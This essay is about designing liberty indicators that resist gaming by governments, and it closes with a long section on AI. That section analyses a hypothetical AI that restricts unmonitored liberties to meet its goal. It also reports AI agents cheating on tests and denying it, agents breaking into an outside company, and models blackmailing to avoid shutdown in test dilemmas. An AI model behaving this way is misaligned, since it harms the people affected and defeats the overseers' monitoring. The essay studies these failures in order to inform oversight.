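Economists can sometimes check a government's figures against evidence that the government does not control. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported economic growth with satellite measurements of night-time light, which generally gets brighter as an economy grows.

Martinez measured how much reported growth accompanied a given increase in light. If a 10 percent increase in light goes with a 3 percent rise in reported output in democracies but a 4 percent rise in autocracies, either autocracies turn light into output differently or they are exaggerating. Across 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, the main estimate was that autocracies overstated yearly growth by about 35 percent. A summary published by the Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a government that reports true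 growth of 2 percent as 2.7 percent. Over 21 years at those rates, output would grow by about 52 percent, but the government would report an increase of about 75 percent.

The difference between democracies and autocracies could have a cause other than exaggeration, such as industries that use less light. Martinez therefore allowed for many differences between countries and looked for patterns that would be hard to explain without exaggeration. The gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), lists these times as years of low growth, years before elections and the period after a country stopped qualifying for foreign aid.

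The gap also depended on whether others could check the figures. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez said that autocracies avoided inflating figures that others can verify, such as international trade. They mainly inflated public investment and government consumption. A general difference in how economies use light would not easily produce this pattern.

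The 35 percent figure is an average, so it cannot show that any one government lied. Estimates are much lower when they let the relationship between light and output vary by country. Martinez also used Freedom House's ratings to decide how autocratic each country was, so errors in those ratings could affect the result. Governments have had little reason to manipulate their lights so far, but if aid depended on brightness, some would install more street lamps.

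### What could do the same for liberty

No single physical trace, such as light, shows how free a country is, so a monitor needs different outside evidence for different claims. Election observers can photograph the results posted at a random sample of polling stations and compare them with the official total. This can expose a government that changes the count after the results are posted, but it cannot detect false votes that were already in the ballot boxes or show that the government kept an opponent off the ballot.

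For internet freedom, engineers abroad can measure whether a country's networks are running, and volunteers inside the country can test which websites load. The government can deny a shutdown but cannot easily hide it from both groups. These tests would miss people who can reach a website but are afraid to post on it.

News articles may help check claims about press freedom. Little and Meng point to research that uses text analysis to measure how much newspapers criticise the government. If an official count shows fewer arrests of journalists while criticism almost disappears, fear among journalists is a more likely explanation than government tolerance. But newspapers may also criticise a government less because it is governing better. Monitors should therefore look at how newspapers cover events that would embarrass any government, such as a deadly train crash or a minister's arrest.

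Asylum decisions provide evidence that the home government does not produce. If that government reports that political arrests have stopped while foreign courts keep accepting new claims from its journalists, its report deserves less trust. Monitors should date each claim by when the persecution happened, because courts may take years to decide. They should also check whether critics can still leave the country, since a government that takes away their passports will reduce the number of claims without treating anyone better.

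## Designing indicators that are harder to game

Outside evidence of this kind exposes gaming after it has happened. A monitor can also design an indicator to make gaming less rewarding, but every such design costs money, reduces openness or makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

### What to count

Counting more forms of suppression leaves a government fewer uncounted ones to switch to. In the earlier example of a ruler with two methods, a penalty of 3 on jailing reporters reduced total suppression from 16 to 14, while the count of jailings fell by half. Suppose the monitor also counts tax cases, and the ruler loses 1.5 for each act of either kind. The ruler now chooses 7 of each, so total suppression is still 14, but the count also falls from 16 to 14, matching the real decline. If the penalty is 3 for each act of either kind, the total falls to 12.

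Adding questions to an indicator also makes each one count for less. In an indicator with 100 equally weighted questions, a government could close every opposition newspaper and lose only a few points. One remedy is to group questions that concern the same people and score the group by its worst answer. Suppose a government scores 2 out of 4 on each of three questions, about arrests of journalists, tax cases against newspapers and withdrawn advertising. It then stops the arrests but brings more tax cases and withdraws more advertising, so its scores become 4, 1 and 1. The average is still 2, but the worst answer falls to 1. However, one mistaken answer can decide the group's score, so the rater has to check the lowest answers with extra care.

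Monitors need to add questions when governments adopt new tactics, but a new question can change a country's score even if nothing in the country has changed. Suppose a country has 60 points out of 100 on ten questions. The monitor adds two questions, and the country gets 2 out of 10 on each. Its score falls from 60 percent to 53 percent, or 64 points out of 120. The monitor should score the new questions for earlier years where there is enough evidence, and publish the old series beside the new one for several years. It should also ask the new questions about every country, or a government whose tactics prompted them can fairly complain of being singled out.

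### How much to disclose

Suppose a ruler can suppress any of ten liberties and gains 2 units of benefit from each one suppressed. A monitor can check only three liberties a year, and the ruler is penalized for each suppressed liberty the monitor finds.

Suppose a ruler gains 2 from suppressing each of ten liberties, and a monitor checks three of them and imposes a penalty of 9 for each one it finds suppressed. A ruler who knows which three the monitor will check leaves those alone and suppresses the other seven. If the monitor instead draws three at random after the year has ended, each liberty has a 3 in 10 chance of being checked. The expected penalty for suppressing one is then 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, which is more than the gain of 2, so the ruler suppresses none.

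With a penalty of 5, the known list still protects three liberties, because the penalty exceeds the ruler's gain of 2 from suppressing each one. Under the random draw, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is less than the gain, so the ruler suppresses all ten. Secrecy therefore helps only when the penalty is large enough, which in this example means above about 6.7 (the gain of 2 divided by the 3 in 10 chance of a check).

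The amount a ruler pays in penalties is a poor guide to which method is better. With a penalty of 5, the ruler pays more in penalties under the random draw than under the known list, but people are less free. Under the random draw, the ruler gains 20, pays 15 and keeps 5. Under the known list, the ruler pays nothing and keeps 14.

When penalties are weak, the monitor can do better than either method by announcing a pool of seven liberties and drawing three from it. With a penalty of 5, the expected penalty for each liberty in the pool is 5 × 3/7, or about 2.1, which is just enough to protect all seven.

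| What the monitor checks | Liberties suppressed, penalty of 5 | Liberties suppressed, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Three liberties announced in advance | 7 | 7 |
| Three drawn from all ten | 10 | 0 |
| Three drawn from an announced pool of seven | 3 | 3 |

The draw does not have to be even. If controlling the press is worth 4 to the ruler instead of 2, an even draw with a penalty of 9 no longer protects the press. The monitor can raise the chance of checking the press to 50 percent and lower the chance for each of the other nine to about 28 percent. The expected penalties are then 4.5 for the press and 2.5 for each of the others. Each penalty is more than the ruler would gain, so all ten are protected again.

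Few liberty indicators carry penalties as strong as the 9 in this example. A bad score may bring an embarrassing news story, or lost aid a year or two later. Most monitors should therefore announce most of what they will check, and reserve random draws for cases where a government has a lot to lose.

### Which governments should get a list

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used the same logic to ask whether schools should tell pupils what a test will cover. Lazear compared pupils to drivers. When there are too few police, hiding them makes the average risk of a fine too low to deter anyone, whereas drivers will slow down where they know the police are waiting. Similarly, pupils who find learning hard may give up on a long syllabus, so a school does better to tell them what they need to know. Pupils who learn easily will study more of the syllabus if they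 cannot predict the questions.

By this argument, a monitor should tell a government exactly what it will check if reform would be a heavy burden, as in a poor state with few trained judges, and reveal less to a state that could easily meet every standard. The argument depends only on how the burden of reform compares with the penalty, so it also applies to a ruler for whom reform is a burden because a free press would bring down the government. Monitors may dislike giving such a ruler the clearest instructions, but when penalties are weak, withholding them would protect nothing.

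### Keeping the weights uncertain

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a milder kind of secrecy, in which a worker knows what the employer will measure but not how much each result will count. The employer wants effort on two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier. If pay is a published weighted sum of the two results, some workers will always neglect the harder task, even when the employer lets them choose between several pay schemes.

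The employer can instead promise to choose between two formulas at random, without the worker knowing which will apply:

Pay = α + βx₁ + kβx₂, or Pay = α + βx₂ + kβx₁

Here *x₁* and *x₂* are the measured results, α is a fixed payment, β is the reward for the favoured task, and *k*, which is less than 1, sets how much the other task earns. A worker who neglects one task will be badly paid if the draw favours it, so a worker who dislikes risk does some of both as insurance. If *k* is 0 and the worker puts some effort into each task, the difference in effort between them is:

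Gap = ln λ / (rβ)

In this formula, λ is how many times as costly the harder task is, and *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk. Doubling *r* halves the gap.

The worker will want higher pay for the added risk. Ederer and colleagues proved that a published scheme is better if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, the worker is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or the employer has little need for both.

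An aid agency could apply this idea by drawing lots at the end of the year to decide whether arrests get three quarters of the weight and tax cases one quarter, or the reverse. A government usually knows better than the agency which method is easier for it to use. The agency also needs progress on both, because either can silence a newspaper. It is less certain that the government will fear the risk of an unfavorable draw. One that depends on aid may fear it, while one with oil income may not. Some governments may also stop trying to qualify unless the agency offers a larger grant.

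Uncertain weights don't deter acts that the indicator doesn't measure. A ruler's dislike of risk wouldn't have protected the ten liberties either when the penalty was 5. Suppressing all ten carries no risk, because the monitor is certain to find exactly three.

### Published targets in English health care

From 2001 the government in England gave each public health care organisation a rating of up to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of published target. Managers whose organisations did badly could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined what followed.

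Reported performance improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission. Among patients on waiting lists, 10 percent had waited that long in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. LSE quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that the approach worked in England.

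Many organisations also gamed the targets. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75 percent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" longer response times to under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the emergency department could see them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which no target covered. Its staff recorded that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

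Surveys of patients help separate real improvements from false ones. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital organisations officially saw 90 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of surveyed patients said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96 percent and the survey figure was 77 percent. The official figures seem to have been much too high in both years, but the survey figure still rose by eight points, so waits probably did get shorter. The outcomes on the list improved while some of those left off it suffered, as happened with the three announced liberties in the example.

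Bevan and Hood proposed making the criteria "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time". They also wanted regular audits of the data, because nobody checked it systematically. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 organisations in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood also proposed random visits and more face-to-face questioning. They did not test these remedies and expected them to reduce gaming rather than end it.

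### Making undisclosed criteria accountable

A rater that keeps its criteria secret can also change them to get the result it wants. When World Bank staff restored China's rank in *Doing Business*, they saw the result first and then chose which data points to revisit. Secret criteria would make this kind of manipulation easier to do and harder to discover. They would also make it harder for governments that sincerely want to reform to know what to fix, and would favor any government with a contact inside the rater's organization.

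A monitor should publish all its standards, because nobody should lose aid for breaking a rule they could not have known. But it can still hide which standards it will check in a given year. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not whether a particular one is switched on.

The monitor can therefore publish its full list of questions, what each answer means and the odds of each check, then hold the draw in public after the year has ended, so that anyone can confirm it was fair and nobody can leak the result beforehand. In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer who chooses the weights after seeing the results does at least as well as one who draws lots, because a worker who neglects a task makes the employer more likely to give that task more weight. But the model assumes that the employer wants the work done. A rater under pressure from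 a powerful government may want something else, so drawing lots is safer than letting the rater choose the weights.

Some criteria do not suit a lottery, such as a new question about a tactic that the monitor has just noticed. The monitor can instead give an outside auditor a sealed copy of the question before the year starts, then publish the question with the scores. The auditor then confirms that nobody rewrote it after seeing the answers. Governments should also be able to appeal individual answers once the evidence is public, as long as the appeal does not expose a source.

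If a monitor publishes its criteria after each year's assessment, governments learn from them. The monitor therefore needs enough good questions that knowing last year's is little help with this year's. Scores based on different questions are hard to compare, so the monitor should calculate its headline score from a fixed, public set of questions and use random checks to test whether the answers are reliable.

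### When to look

Some US air pollution monitors operate only every third, sixth or twelfth day, on a predictable schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study the six-day schedule and found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cleaner readings. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) also found that air pollution was under-reported.

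The Committee to Protect Journalists counts jailed reporters every December, so governments can predict when the census will happen. A second count on a randomly chosen date would show whether they free reporters shortly before the census and arrest others soon after it. Because this would add to the researchers' work, they might do it only for countries whose numbers drop suddenly.

Making checks unpredictable can matter more than making them frequent. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2019), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned police stations in Rajasthan, India, to hold drunk-driving checkpoints either at the best location or at three locations in rotation. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 percent and deaths by 25 percent, while fixed ones had no significant effect. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* adds that more frequent checks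 helped only when they came as a surprise.

Frequent checks can teach people how to avoid them. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) studied inspections of market stalls during the month when Chile bans sales of hake, an overfished species. Researchers posed as shoppers to see whether vendors still sold it. Predictable inspections became less effective over time, and frequent ones worked less well than occasional ones. Vendors learned, for example, to hide the hake and sell it to customers who asked.

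In the model, each inspection makes a vendor think another is more likely, but the vendor also learns where inspectors don't look. Suppose selling hake brings in 10, the fine is 40 and the chance of an inspection is 30 percent. Selling openly yields an average of 10 − 12 = −2, so the vendor stops. If the vendor learns to escape half the fines by spending 2 to hide the fish, selling yields 10 − 6 − 2 = 2, so the vendor starts again.

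Prison guards learn which cells inspectors visit and which records they request, and can prepare for those checks. Inspectors should therefore vary what they examine as well as when they come. Governments can turn away visitors who have no right to enter unannounced, so monitors can more easily surprise them by collecting evidence that needs no permission, such as phone interviews or tests of whether websites load.

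A monitor too small to check everything may do better by concentrating its effort. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) showed in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that occasional bursts of intense checking can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime. In the ten-liberties example, a monitor facing weak penalties could pick three liberties at random each January, announce them and watch them all year. This protects no more liberties at once than a fixed list of three, but the ruler cannot build a permanent system for restricting the other seven because the selection changes each year.

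### Whom to ask

A government that supplies its own figures can also decide when to stop collecting them. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a test of whether local governments in the United States skip pollution monitoring when they expect bad air. They used the governments' own pollution alerts to infer when officials expected it. A liberty monitor could similarly check whether prison statistics are missing more often for months with large protests.

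An indicator is also harder to game if the rater scores a refusal to answer as 0 instead of filling the gap with the country's average. Suppose a government expects 2 out of 10 for prison conditions and averages 6 on everything else. By refusing access to its prisons, it would gain 4 points on that question if the rater used the average, but lose 2 if refusals scored 0. The rater has to distinguish refusals from poor record-keeping, though, or it will lower the scores of countries that just lack the data.

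Having a second organization measure the same thing helps, even if it covers only a few places. *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs for local VS US* (2021) reports that Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann found statistically significant differences between readings from local governments' monitors and those from US embassies and consulates. Researchers can use such differences to decide which readings to investigate, though a difference alone does not prove which reading is wrong.

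Surveys let monitors ask the people whose freedom is at stake. Questions about events, such as whether an employer has warned someone about a political post, work better than questions about how free people feel, because people who have never known a free press may not miss it. General-population surveys measure common experiences well but rare ones badly. If one adult in 1,000 was detained for political reasons last year, a survey of 2,000 people will find about two. Monitors learn more about torture and detention by interviewing victims they reach through clinics, lawyers and families, although these interviews cannot show how common the abuse is.

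Fear can distort the answers to either kind of survey. One technique asks respondents to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't reveal any respondent's true answer for certain. If 60 percent answer "yes", about 50 points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who told the truth, so the real share is about 20 percent. However, the survey in this example needs six times as many respondents to be as precise as a direct question answered honestly.

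Local sources often know things that surveys miss, but a monitor must be able to protect them. Researchers can store names separately from testimony, so that a stolen laptop does not reveal both, and avoid collecting details they do not need. Before publishing, they should ask how many people could have known each fact. If only three people saw a prisoner's injuries, leaving out their names gives them little protection. Anonymous evidence is harder for readers to check, so an outside reviewer, bound to secrecy, should examine a random sample of the files.

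Using several raters helps most when they rely on different evidence. Suppose each rater's score has a typical error of 10 points, and the errors correlate at 0.5 because the raters all read the same reports. The average of five raters then has a typical error of about 7.7 points, and hiring 15 more lowers it only to 7.2. If the original five used more varied sources and the correlation fell to 0.2, the error would be 6. A monitor should therefore pay for new sources before it hires more raters.

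Raters should also describe in writing what they saw. Bevan and Hood note that star ratings would have missed the high death rate in a children's heart surgery unit in Bristol in the 1990s, but that visitors might have heard about it from distressed staff. A written account can likewise describe a new form of pressure before anyone has written a question about it. Written accounts are harder to compare than numbers. A biased rater can also slant them, so raters should cite specific evidence for each claim that affects a score.

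### What follows from a bad score

Strong penalties make random checks work, but they also make cheating more valuable. According to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt found that teachers may cheat more, for instance by changing pupils' answers, as the rewards for high test scores grow. In the ten-liberties example, a ruler who learns the draw in advance can suppress the seven liberties that won't be checked and keep 14. Without the leak, the ruler would keep 5 if the penalty was 5 and nothing if it was 9. The leak is worth 9 under the lower penalty and 14 under the higher one. A monitor that raises its penalties must therefore also spend more on protecting its staff from bribes and threats.

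Pass marks encourage governments to do just enough, much as English ambulance services tended to reach their 75 percent target without going far beyond it. A grant that rises gradually with the score would reward progress at every level but would be harder to explain to a legislature. Requiring governments to improve on last year's score creates another problem, because a good year makes the next target harder. Bevan and Hood quote an old observation that a wise Soviet factory director would exceed the plan by 5 percent but never by 25. A government might likewise release some prisoners this year and hold the rest until the next review. Judging governments against a fixed standard over several years reduces the incentive to delay.

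A bad score can also lead to an investigation instead of an automatic penalty. Bevan and Hood cite a description of most indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that they prompt questions instead of giving answers. An investigation can find tactics that the score didn't capture and correct a rater's mistake before a country loses aid. But it takes longer and gives donors a chance to excuse their allies. Donors can limit both problems by setting a deadline and publishing the findings along with their decision.

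### An order of work for a small budget

A monitor with two or three researchers cannot do all of this. A sensible order for one country would be:

1. **Forecast the evasion.** Decide who will use the score, then write down which uncounted methods this government could afford. This takes only a few days.
2. **Protect sources before interviewing anyone.** The monitor can correct a bad question next year, but it cannot undo a leak. If it can't keep names safe, it should work from court records, official gazettes and people abroad.
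3. **Find one source that the government does not control.** Following 50 known critics by name costs much less than a national survey and covers arrests, tax cases and travel bans together.
4. **Publish a short, fixed list of questions.** Include the methods from the forecast, and keep a cumulative baseline so that small losses add up in the record.
5. **Add a few surprise checks.** Draw them from a published list, after the year has ended if the penalties are strong. If they are weak, announce a smaller pool or name the checks in advance.
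6. **Test the first large improvement for gaming before announcing it.** A government that gets credit for a false improvement has a reason to repeat the trick.
7. **Share the cost of a survey.** Adding five questions to one that another organisation already runs is far cheaper than starting a new one. The monitor should pay for more raters only after this, unless the existing ones disagree widely.

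## When the monitored actor is a capable AI

When a government games an indicator, some of its officials usually know they are doing so. But an AI could restrict freedom in ways an indicator does not count, even if nobody intends to mislead the people who rely on that indicator.

Suppose a government puts a powerful AI in charge of preventing an engineered pandemic. The AI can order laboratory inspections, screen travellers and adjust what online platforms recommend. It must not reduce any of ten listed liberties, and monitors check every year that it has not jailed journalists, blocked websites or banned meetings. The AI calculates that an attack would be slightly less likely if fewer people read about certain laboratory methods. Deleting the articles would count as censorship, so it ranks them lower in search results. It also delays visas for some biologists and advises insurers to charge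 their laboratories more. Each of these steps lowers the risk a little, and the yearly checks don't cover any of them.

The AI may record all of this accurately and explain it to anyone who asks, because it has no reason to hide steps that nobody told it to avoid. This is still gaming, even without any intent to deceive, because the ten scores stay the same while biologists lose some of their freedom to publish, travel and work.

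There appears to be no documented case of an AI suppressing liberties in ways that a monitoring metric misses. The reasons to take this possibility seriously come from theory and from experiments on other tasks.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, called this problem the nearest unblocked strategy. If an AI searches for the best way to reach a goal and its programmers forbid the method it finds, the next best method is often a close variant that the ban does not cover. As *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, the forbidden method probably served the goal well, so similar methods are likely to as well.

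Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI with the goal of making people happy. As the AI becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it starts designing a new one. After more bans, it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then advertising it. When the programmers penalise that too, the AI goes back to harmless chores and the problem seems solved. But it keeps improving until it can alter people's brains directly, which no penalty covers, and by then the programmers can no longer change its goal.

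The AI behaved well for a period before the end because it had temporarily run out of harmful options, although the bans were still incomplete. Monitors should treat a clean record on ten listed liberties as similarly weak evidence about the next version of an AI, which may be able to do things the current one cannot.

Yudkowsky expects the problem to arise when an AI chooses actions by their results, it has too many options for anyone to list, and its programmers cannot state exactly what they value. A ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses works because anyone can check the other eight squares, but nobody can list every way to discourage a biologist from publishing.

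The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that people were unlikely to build an AI that maximises one thing subject to a list of improvised penalties, because the design looked doomed. Yudkowsky agreed that the design was bad, and the two disagreed mainly about whether better ones would escape the problem. He suspected that other designs would also end up searching a wide range of options for the highest-scoring one. Christiano's reply is less reassuring for liberties than for AI in general, because laws are often lists of prohibitions, so a legislature could easily give an AI a goal and a list of things it must not do.

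Yudkowsky's alternative is to list what the AI may do instead of what it may not. The AI in the pandemic example could fund vaccines and inspect laboratories, and would need permission for anything else. This would prevent it from lowering articles' rank in search results, but also from using a good idea that nobody had foreseen. It could still misuse a permitted power, such as by inspecting its critics' laboratories far more often than others.

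### What happens to liberties that a target leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically what happens when an AI's target omits some of the things people value. In the model, people value *L* attributes of the world and are better off with more of any of them. The attributes share a limit, such as money or attention, so increasing one eventually requires reducing another. The designers give the AI a target that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The AI keeps changing the world until the target is as high as possible.

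If this process settles down, every attribute omitted from the target ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the target includes, so the target would not yet be as high as possible.

That need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that, whichever attributes the designers chose for the target, the AI will eventually push people below any given level of welfare, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can get bad enough to bring welfare below that level.

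A small example, adapted from one of theirs, has four attributes. Safety from a pandemic is *a*, the counted liberties together are *b*, and two uncounted liberties, privacy and freedom to travel, are *c* and *d*. Welfare is the sum of the four, none of them can fall below zero, and the shared limit is:

a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100

At the start, safety is at 1, the counted liberties are at 7, and privacy and travel are at 5 each, so welfare is 18. The AI has to make people as safe as it can without letting the counted liberties fall below 7. Suppose it reduces privacy and travel equally.

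| Safety | Counted liberties | Privacy | Travel | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| 4 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 19.4 |
| 6 | 7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 7.14 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The indicator stays at 7 throughout. People are better off at first, because they have little safety and gain a lot of it for a small loss of liberty. Once safety passes about 6.3, they are worse off than before the AI started. The last step adds 0.14 to safety and removes 2 units of liberty.

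The theorem concerns an AI that tries to raise everything in its target, while the AI here only has to keep the counted liberties from falling. The reasoning still applies because the AI can always gain some safety by reducing privacy or travel. Counting more liberties reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the monitor also counts privacy, the AI reduces only travel, and welfare ends at 17.1 instead of 14.1, which is still below 18.

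A target can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight mistake of this kind can have severe results. The paper describes an AI that can reach a valuable goal only occasionally but can stay at a stepping stone towards it indefinitely. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the AI can reach it once every 1,000 days, an average of 0.1 points a day. If the designers mistakenly give 5 points for each day at the stepping stone, the AI scores higher by never leaving it. Emergency powers are a stepping stone of this kind, and an AI that gets a small reward for holding them may keep them and never finish the work that would make them unnecessary.

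### The remedies and their limits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider an AI that leaves every omitted attribute as it was. Any rise in a suitably designed target is then a real gain. In the example, keeping privacy and travel at 5 and the counted liberties at 7 would leave no room for more safety. If the AI could trade counted liberties for safety, counted liberties and safety could both move to 5, and welfare would reach its maximum of 20. A strict ban on reducing counted liberties therefore either blocks the improvement or forces all the reductions onto the uncounted ones. It is also hard to tell an AI to leave something alone if nobody has thought to name it.

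Another remedy is to change the target as the world changes. The target should include whatever people would gain most from having a little more of, given what they must give up to get it. In the example, that is safety at first, but once safety reaches about 4.1, privacy and travel matter just as much. Overseers should then change the target or stop the AI. If they check once a year and the AI raises safety from 1 to 7 in a month, they will be too late.

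Regularly changing the target works in the model only if the AI never reduces an omitted attribute without using what it saves. An AI that could destroy liberty for almost no gain would be safe only if people switched it off immediately. The AI must also change the world slowly relative to how fast people react, and must not stop them from changing the target. Combining regular changes of target with a requirement to leave everything else alone leads to the best possible outcome in the model, but it also requires overseers to know how much each liberty matters at every step.

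The theorem's conditions may not hold. Its shared limit is fixed, but a real AI might invent a vaccine that makes people safer without reducing their liberty. An AI that stops once the risk is low enough would also avoid the worst results, and in the example a target of 4 leaves everyone better off. Liberties may also protect each other. A free press makes mass surveillance harder to sustain, so an AI that really had to leave the press alone might find privacy harder to reduce than it is in the model.

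Modern AI systems do more than maximise a written formula. From human writing, a language model learns a great deal about what people value, including things its instructions never mention. Many models would probably recognise that delaying a biologist's visa restricts freedom, even if no list of restrictions included visas. Experiments are needed to show how much this knowledge affects what they do when a score is at stake.

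### How current AI systems pursue a score

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without achieving the task's purpose. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that most known instances were discovered after the fact in leading systems, where controlled study is impractical. Researchers have since begun to measure reward hacking across many models.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two recent Anthropic models scored 4.1 percent. These differences suggest that how a developer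 trains a model strongly affects how often it cheats, and that frequent cheating is not inevitable.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models behave when cheating is forbidden. They gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles each and tools that included web search. A model could solve a puzzle honestly, look up a published solution, or search the test system's files for the answer. Each model tried every puzzle with no rule against cheating, with a short rule, and with a strict rule that listed the forbidden acts and threatened automatic failure.

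| | No rule | Short rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts with any cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Attempts that searched the web for a solution | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Attempts that searched the test system for the answer | 15 | 29 | 20 |

(The middle column leaves out one model that mostly stopped without trying.) With no rule, 37 percent of the passes involved cheating. The strict rule reduced cheating by about three quarters, and the share of puzzles that models solved honestly rose from 26.1 to 34.4 percent.

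Under the strict rule, web searches fell sharply while searches of the test system rose from 15 to 20, and seven models searched the system for the first time. This is consistent with models replacing one method with the other, but the rise could be chance because each model tried each puzzle only once under each rule. Both rules also banned both methods, so the models were not looking for a gap in the rule. The experiment is better evidence that a clear ban prevents much of what it names than that it pushes models towards something else. It does not test what models do when a ban omits a harmful method, which is the case that matters for a list of liberties.

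Models sometimes cheat knowingly. In seven attempts under the strict rule, the model mentioned the rule and then broke it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Cheating can also harm people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. The score did not account for harm to Hugging Face. The break-in harmed an outside company but did not restrict anyone's civil liberties.

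### What happens when developers train on the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest evidence on whether good behaviour in listed cases extends to unlisted ones. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and some models blackmailed the engineer. Other dilemmas gave the AI a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

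The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas, so Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of them and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI refused to misbehave. They also tried responses that discussed the AI's values and reasons. In a third set of training data, the users faced the ethical problems instead of the AI. They asked for advice, and the AI gave careful answers based on Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why.

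| Training data | Amount, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more attention to values and reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows did equally well on the test but differed in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, while the model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas before releasing it. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later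 Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues call direct training on the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Developers who trained an AI on ten listed liberties would run the same risk. Its score on those ten would improve, but it might not treat an eleventh any better. This could happen even if the developers sincerely believed they were fixing the problem.

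The reasons behind the answers seemed to matter more than the answers themselves. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, misbehaviour in the test rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent, although none of the stories was written specifically about blackmail.

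These results come mostly from one company's small and mid-sized models, and the audits can also miss things. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of the methods work, and do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, as Transformer reported of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well in real use.

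### How an AI differs from a government

A parliament may need months to pass a law, while an AI that runs a visa system can change how it treats applicants in seconds. It could impose thousands of small restrictions on freedom, each acceptable on its own, between two editions of an annual index. A government also needs officials to carry out its orders, some of whom refuse or talk to reporters. Much of the evidence about governments comes from such people, including the officer who explained why he stopped a beating and whoever passed on India's internal files. An AI that does the work of a thousand officials leaves far fewer potential witnesses.

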